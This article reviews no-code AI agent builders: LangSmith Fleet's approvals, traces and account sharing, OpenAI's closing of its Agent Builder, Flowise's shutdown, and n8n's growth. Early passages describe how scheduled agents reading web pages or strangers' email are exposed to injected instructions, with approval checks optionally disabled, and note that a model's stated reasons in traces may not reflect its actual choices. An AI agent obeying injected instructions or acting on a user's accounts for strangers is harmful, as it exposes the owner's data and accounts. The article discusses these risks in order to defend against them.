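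Users can turn this check off, an option Chase calls "yolo mode". The documentation recommends this for agents that run on a schedule, so they can save information when nobody is there to approve it. This is risky advice for agents that read web pages or strangers' email every morning, because they are the most exposed to injected instructions and people watch them least. In late July 2026 LangChain added a built-in skill that helps an agent reduce its tools and require approval for sensitive actions, which may catch some of the worst setups.

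Approval requests go to the Inbox, a page that shows the activity of all of a user's agents. Since July, users have also been able to approve or deny actions in Slack. This should make it easier to keep approvals switched on, because people no longer have to open another program to approve each message before an agent posts it.

Fleet also records every run as a trace, a step-by-step log of the model's outputs and tool calls. For example, a trace would have revealed the unopened lab report in *HANDBOOK.md*. But someone has to read the trace, and LangSmith's cloud service deletes traces after 14 days by default. A model's stated reason also may not be what led to its choice, so LangChain overstates what traces show when it says they explain why an agent made each decision.

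### Sharing and credentials

At the March launch, an agent's owner could share it with particular colleagues or the whole workspace, at three levels of permission: "run" to use the agent, "clone" to copy it, and "edit" to change the original. In June, LangChain simplified this to a choice of who can use the agent and who can edit it, with a separate option to publish it as a template for others to copy.

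When people share an agent in Fleet, the accounts it uses to open documents or send messages depend on its type. An "Assistant" uses the account of whoever is talking to it, and a "Claw" always uses the same accounts. Chase (2026), in *Two different types of agent authorization*, traces the second type to OpenClaw, an agent whose users sometimes let other people send it messages.

His example of an Assistant is an agent for new employees that can search the document service Notion and the personnel system Rippling. When Alice asks it a question, it can open her private pages and personnel record but not Bob's, and the reverse is true when Bob asks.

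Chase's own email agent is a Claw. When anyone emails him, the agent checks his calendar and tries to reply on his behalf, so it needs his access rather than the sender's. This could let strangers use his accounts, so Chase requires approval before the agent sends an email or a calendar invitation. A team can also give a Claw its own accounts, with access only to what all its users may see. LangChain did this for an agent that monitors competitors and answers product questions.

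Even with separate accounts, users share an Assistant's memory, so the Assistant could save something sensitive about Alice and bring it up in a conversation with Bob. In March 2026 the only protection was to limit who could edit the agent, including its memory. Chase said separate memory for each user would come later.

### Does it answer the two complaints?

Chase complained that visual builders are too hard for non-technical users and become unmanageable as tasks grow. LangSmith Agent Builder makes a good attempt at solving the first problem, because a person can get an agent running without learning what a node is. OpenAI now recommends its own plain-language product, Workspace Agents, for jobs that suit this approach.

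Soon after the launch, the software developer Pini Shvartsman argued in *LangSmith Agent Builder* that the opening conversation only postpones the difficulty of writing a prompt. When the agent does something unexpected, the user has to work out why, which Shvartsman thought wasn't much easier than writing code. Memory makes fixing the agent easier than that, since the user can often just tell it what to do differently. But with Chase's vendor list, correcting the agent made its instructions worse, and it took someone who understood the system to notice.

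Chase also describes the intended users as "technically lite citizen developers", a narrower group than the "everyone in an organization" of the October announcement. These users may be more comfortable than the average office worker with text files, connected accounts and approval settings.

The product does less to address the second complaint. Sproul and Crowder wrote that it lets people take on more complex tasks than simple workflows, whereas Chase's table had recommended no-code agents only for tasks of low complexity. They suggested moving parts of the job into subagents when a prompt grows too large, which is sensible but much like putting part of a large diagram behind a single box. In guidance published with the preview, LangChain recommended LangGraph for production workflows that need fine-grained control, which fits Chase's table better than Sproul and Crowder's claim does.

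There is little independent evidence about how the product performs. Shvartsman, who was commenting on the announcement and didn't report any tests, considered its reliability at scale an open question. The usage figures come from LangChain, which said in December 2025 that users had built "thousands of agents" and six weeks later, in *Now GA* (2026), that teams had put thousands into production. LangChain didn't say how many people had made them or how many were still running after a month.

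## What became of visual workflow builders, and how people responded

Chase's essay seems to have drawn few published replies. OpenAI's Agent Builder got more attention, and two early articles about it were more concerned with how dependent on OpenAI people would become than with whether they should draw workflows.

About a week after the launch, ShiftMag's *OpenAI Killed Off Cheap ChatGPT Wrappers… Or Did It?* compared the canvas to n8n and LangFlow. The canvas had fewer options than n8n, but users could download a finished workflow as Python or TypeScript. ShiftMag recommended it for quick prototypes, a use Chase had set aside in his essay. Product owners could change the workflow and prompts without code, but a developer still had to do some work before it went live. This slightly supports Chase's complaint that these tools are harder than they look.

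ShiftMag's main reservation was lock-in. Developers could easily swap one company's language model for another's, but anyone leaving AgentKit would have to rebuild many components. Holmes (2025) reported in *OpenAI Makes it Easier to Build Agents—and Harder to Switch Models* that OpenAI wanted to use the tools to win customers from Anthropic and Google. Within eight months, those customers learned that OpenAI was closing the product and that they would have to rebuild anyway.

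### OpenAI closes its Agent Builder

On 3 June 2026 OpenAI announced, in a notice added to its original AgentKit announcement, that Agent Builder and Evals, its product for testing AI systems, would no longer be available from 30 November. It recommended its Agents SDK for workflows that should continue as code, and Workspace Agents for jobs "better suited to natural language prompting". On 1 December, Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, still described the Evals closure as scheduled for the day before, so the evidence that the tools closed on time is OpenAI's own timetable.

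OpenAI dropped the visual canvas and kept code and plain language, the two alternatives that Chase said were reducing the need for visual builders. This may not mean OpenAI agreed with him, since it had to send its users somewhere and the Agents SDK had existed since March 2025, seven months before the canvas. OpenAI gave no reason for the closure and didn't say how many people used the product.

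OpenAI also closed products that had nothing to do with diagrams. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company announced on the same day the end of Evals and of reusable prompts, which developers stored with OpenAI and called from their own software. A month earlier, it had started to close its self-service fine-tuning platform. Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* that OpenAI withdrew the browser in July, after ten months. The canvas may have been just one of many products that OpenAI no longer wanted to maintain.

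In *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread about the stored prompts, some developers discussed whether OpenAI was dropping everything it hosted for them. That would explain why OpenAI told developers to move their prompts into their own code, and it would explain the closure of the canvas equally well. Another forum user thought the closure "was clearly coming" because the product had received so little support after its launch. In *Agent Builder no longer accessible in Dashboard?*, a user had already found it missing from the dashboard's menu, although a direct link apparently still worked.

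OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs, chatbots that people set up by writing instructions in plain language. Its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* tells users to consider replacing them with plugins. The title of Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026) gives the date. Closing a canvas doesn't prove that diagrams failed, since by the same reasoning closing custom GPTs would prove that instructions failed. However, plugins also hold reusable instructions, while OpenAI offered canvas users no other canvas. This gives Chase some support, but only as evidence of what one company thought worth keeping.

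### What the canvas users lost

Workspace Agents is the replacement for people who don't write code. According to Classmethod's *OpenAI AgentKit Has Fragmented* (2026), users describe an agent in ordinary language and share it with their team. The agent can connect to software such as Slack and Salesforce, and it keeps running in the cloud when they are offline. OpenAI offers Workspace Agents only on ChatGPT's business and education plans, and the agents run inside ChatGPT. They suit a company automating its own office work, but they are a poor substitute for a workflow built on the canvas to power a chat window on an outside website.

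One user in that position opened the forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026). They ran chat windows for several clients, using workflows hosted by OpenAI. OpenAI was keeping ChatKit, the part of AgentKit that provides the windows, but ChatKit users would now need their own servers. The user wrote that this made the tool "economically unviable".

Someone argued in reply that the cost was lower than it looked, because one server could run the same code for every client and store each client's instructions and tools as data. The user then built a server on IBM's cloud. It took almost 20 seconds to start after sitting idle, and keeping it running would have cost $15 to $30 a month. Another user had a similar server on Amazon's cloud that started in about three seconds, and the first user decided to copy it.

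The replacement turned out to be affordable, at least for people who could set up a web server, but it was less convenient. One person in the thread wrote that "Agent Builder was much easier" and that they already missed it.

Chase expected cheap code generation to make the move to code easier, and it probably did help here. One volunteer shared an untested starter kit that had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, study an exported workflow and plan its migration. But much of the trouble in the thread was with hosting, which OpenAI had previously handled. A visual builder that includes hosting saves its users from arranging that as well as from writing code. LangChain sells hosting for coded agents through LangSmith, so people who move to code can avoid running a server themselves, but they then have to choose and pay a hosting provider.

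Lebedel (2026), in *AI Agent Builder Sunset*, argues that for large organisations the diagram is the easy part to move. Every connection to a company's email or personnel system needs fresh permission, often after a security review, and the old log of what each agent did may disappear with the vendor. He writes that a team could move a workflow in an afternoon and then wait six weeks for approvals. He gives no source for the six weeks, and he works for StackOne, which sells a way around these delays. A firm leaving LangSmith Fleet, which doesn't use diagrams, could take its agent's files along but would still have to reconnect its accounts.

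### The end of Flowise

Flowise is better evidence for Chase, because its makers said why they were stopping. In October 2025 he named it among the companies doing a "fantastic job" with workflow builders. By then it belonged to Workday, which makes personnel and finance software and had announced the purchase on 14 August (Workday, 2025).

Flowise stopped all development on 27 July 2026, according to its closing notice (Flowise, 2026). It planned to archive the code on 10 August and end its team's support on 31 August. Anyone may still copy the code and continue the project. Flowise explained that as models got better at reasoning, developers increasingly relied on coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw for complex tasks. It added that the usual low-code workflow "quickly hits the limit when it comes to complexity".

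This is very close to Chase's second complaint, and it comes from people who had spent years building the kind of tool he criticised. It also supports his prediction about code. But the notice is about developers, whereas Chase had written about people who can't program. Developers could always write code, and better coding agents made doing so more attractive. Flowise's notice doesn't say whether its non-technical users had found anything better.

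Workday's ownership makes the case harder to interpret. In September 2025 Workday announced Workday Flowise Agent Builder, a low-code tool for its own platform. A company that has bought a product for its own customers may see little reason to keep maintaining a free version for everyone else. The notice doesn't mention Workday, so there is no way to tell how much the ownership mattered.

Judging by its public numbers, Flowise did not close for lack of interest. It had more than 47,000 stars on GitHub, the site where it published its code, when Workday bought it, and more than 55,000 when it closed, according to Lebedel. But a star is only a bookmark, and people rarely remove one, so the total would probably have risen even if many people had stopped using the product.

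### Krebs's explanation

In *The death of AI workflow builders*, Krebs extends Flowise's reasoning to the whole market. He thinks the canvas solved problems that turned out to be temporary. When OpenAI launched its Agent Builder, models could take in less text at once, agent loops were expensive and unreliable, and complicated tasks required chaining prompts by hand, which boxes and lines made manageable.

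Then models improved at planning, using tools and following long instructions. Krebs dates the change to the release of Claude Opus 4.5, soon after OpenAI's launch, when Claude Code took off. Coding agents could now write and maintain workflow code, which he considers much easier than configuring a complicated diagram. He quotes Flowise as saying that "developers moved on to coding agents", but those words are a fair summary of part of Flowise's notice and don't appear in it.

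Krebs also says that visual builders from Microsoft and Google have been withdrawn or are being phased out, and that several startups have closed or been acquired for their staff. This would make the decline much broader than two products. But he gives no dates or reasons for the Microsoft and Google closures, and large companies often rename or merge products, so his list is weaker evidence than Flowise's explanation.

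His account supports the code side of Chase's squeeze more than the agent side. Krebs wants an ordinary script to do the work and an agent to repair the script when it breaks. His company, Kadoa, collects data from websites this way. When a site changes its layout, an agent finds the fault, rewrites and tests the code, and passes the problem to a person if it can't fix it. Krebs is describing his own product, but the design makes sense for a job that runs thousands of times and changes occasionally, because the script is cheap and predictable on most runs and the agent only costs money when something has gone wrong.

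Krebs is also more cautious than Chase about the benefits of cheap code. He says that writing a workflow has become very cheap, but running and maintaining it at scale has not, and proving that its output is correct remains difficult. The forum users moving off OpenAI's canvas ran into problems with running and maintaining their workflows within weeks.

### n8n and the case for the canvas

n8n looked healthy at the end of 2026, though it should have been in trouble by then if Krebs were right about the whole category. At the end of November, OpenAlternative's *n8n* listed more than 500 integrations, human approval steps and optional code, and showed about 212,500 GitHub stars, roughly three times its 2025 figure. Star counts can mislead, as Flowise showed, but n8n was also still in active development. Ganglani (2026), who built the same agent with n8n and OpenAI's Agent Builder in *Tested*,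 noted two days before OpenAI's deadline that n8n "ships daily".

The best figures on n8n's business come from a 2025 interview that apparently predates AgentKit, Sequoia Capital's *n8n CEO Jan Oberhauser on Building the Universal AI Automation Layer*. One of the hosts said that n8n had added about four times as much revenue in eight months as in its first five or six years. About 75% of customers were using its AI features. The host was an investor with access to n8n's board meetings, so he was well informed but hardly neutral. The figures show that a visual builder could grow very quickly while agents were improving, but coding agents had not yet made most of the gains that Krebs describes.

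Oberhauser argues for visual automation on the grounds that companies use many different applications and models, and n8n connects any of them to any other. This argument has little to do with how complex a task is. He doesn't know which model will win and says his customers don't need to know either, because they can change models without rebuilding the rest. OpenAI's canvas, by contrast, tied its users to OpenAI. Some organisations also choose n8n because they can run it on their own servers and control where their data goes.

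He had worried that AI might be "the demise of the company". At first n8n, like its competitors, offered little more than a box that sent a request to OpenAI. It then added boxes for complete agents, to which users attach a model, memory and tools. People could then do with a few clicks what had taken a Python script. Like the agent nodes on OpenAI's canvas, these boxes make Chase's distinction between workflow builders and agent builders less clear, and they let n8n benefit from better models too.

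It is unclear whether non-technical people can manage this. In *Developer relations leader at N8n on automation beyond chatbots*, Asplund interviewed an unnamed n8n insider, who divided n8n's users into three groups. People with no programming knowledge tend to set up one simple task and then stop using it. Professional developers use n8n to save time. Most users are in between, often people with a small business or a side project who are willing to learn the basics of JSON (a text format for data), JavaScript or Python.

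n8n's typical user has to learn some JavaScript, so the tool is not easy for the average office worker, although the insider called it "extremely easy". Chase was right about that, but wrong to treat it as much of a threat to the business, because these in-between users stay the longest and build the most workflows. The insider admitted that they stay partly because they are reluctant to start again, having put so much effort into learning one platform, and can't easily judge how hard it would be to leave. That reluctance could last for years, or it could weaken quickly once a coding agent can move their workflows for them.

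The insider also expected competitors to overtake n8n "very quickly", mainly because the company was too slow to turn users' workflows into templates for others. This is a management problem that a better-run visual workflow builder would avoid.

Newer products combine several ways of building agents. OpenAlternative's *Sim* describes a tool in which people can build them by chat, on a canvas or in code. The tool has about 30,000 stars, far fewer than n8n. If this design catches on, Chase's three rows will become three views inside one product, and it will be hard to tell which is being squeezed.

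### One company's failure?

Companies and publishers with a stake in no-code tools drew a different lesson from OpenAI's exit. Pickaxe, which sells an alternative, asked whether a business should depend on another company's product plans. (Its own customers do exactly that, of course.)

*OpenAI Is Killing Its No-Code Agent Builder* (nocode.tech, 2026) makes this argument most fully. It argues that OpenAI failed because building for non-programmers is a specialised skill. A good no-code product has to recover from errors, control who can see what, track versions and handle data in the wrong format. Companies such as Zapier learned to do this by watching users struggle for years, while OpenAI's expertise is in models.

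This explanation is plausible, and n8n's survival fits it better than it fits Krebs's account. It would also explain why OpenAI's canvas got so little support after launch. But nocode.tech has no inside information about OpenAI's decision, and it is wrong to claim that neither replacement is a no-code product, since people set up Workspace Agents in ordinary language.

The article's other evidence concerns no-code tools in general: Genspark, a startup that reached $36 million in annual recurring revenue in 45 days, and the research firm Gartner's first market map of no-code agent builders. But Genspark's customers buy finished agents that do research, make slides and place phone calls, and nothing in the article suggests that they draw diagrams. Gartner's map features Glean, a company search tool that later added agents. A market for no-code agents would fit Chase's view just as well. The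 article makes a good case that people who can't program will pay for agents, but it doesn't establish whether they want to build them on a visual canvas.

### What Chase said next

The articles by Krebs, Lebedel, Classmethod and nocode.tech don't mention Chase's essay or report any comment from him on OpenAI's closure. His fullest statement on workflows since the essay was in the early 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, before the closure.

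Chase divided the history of agents into three periods. The first models could only turn text into more text, so developers used single prompts or short chains of them. Later models could choose between options, so developers built branching structures in which the model picked the path at each fork. In the third period, developers use a plain loop, which Chase called "the core idea of agents all along".

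As a result, he said, task-specific details that developers used to build into LangGraph are moving into an agent's tools and instructions. This goes further than his October essay, because it means agents are taking over work from coded workflows as well as from visual builders. LangChain still has a use for LangGraph whichever design people prefer, because Deep Agents runs on it.

Chase didn't say that fixed steps were obsolete, and one of his examples depends on them. He said that when Klarna's automated first reply to a customer fails, a long-running agent investigates in the background and writes a report for the employee who takes over. The agent chooses how to investigate, but someone at Klarna decided in advance when it starts and who gets the report.
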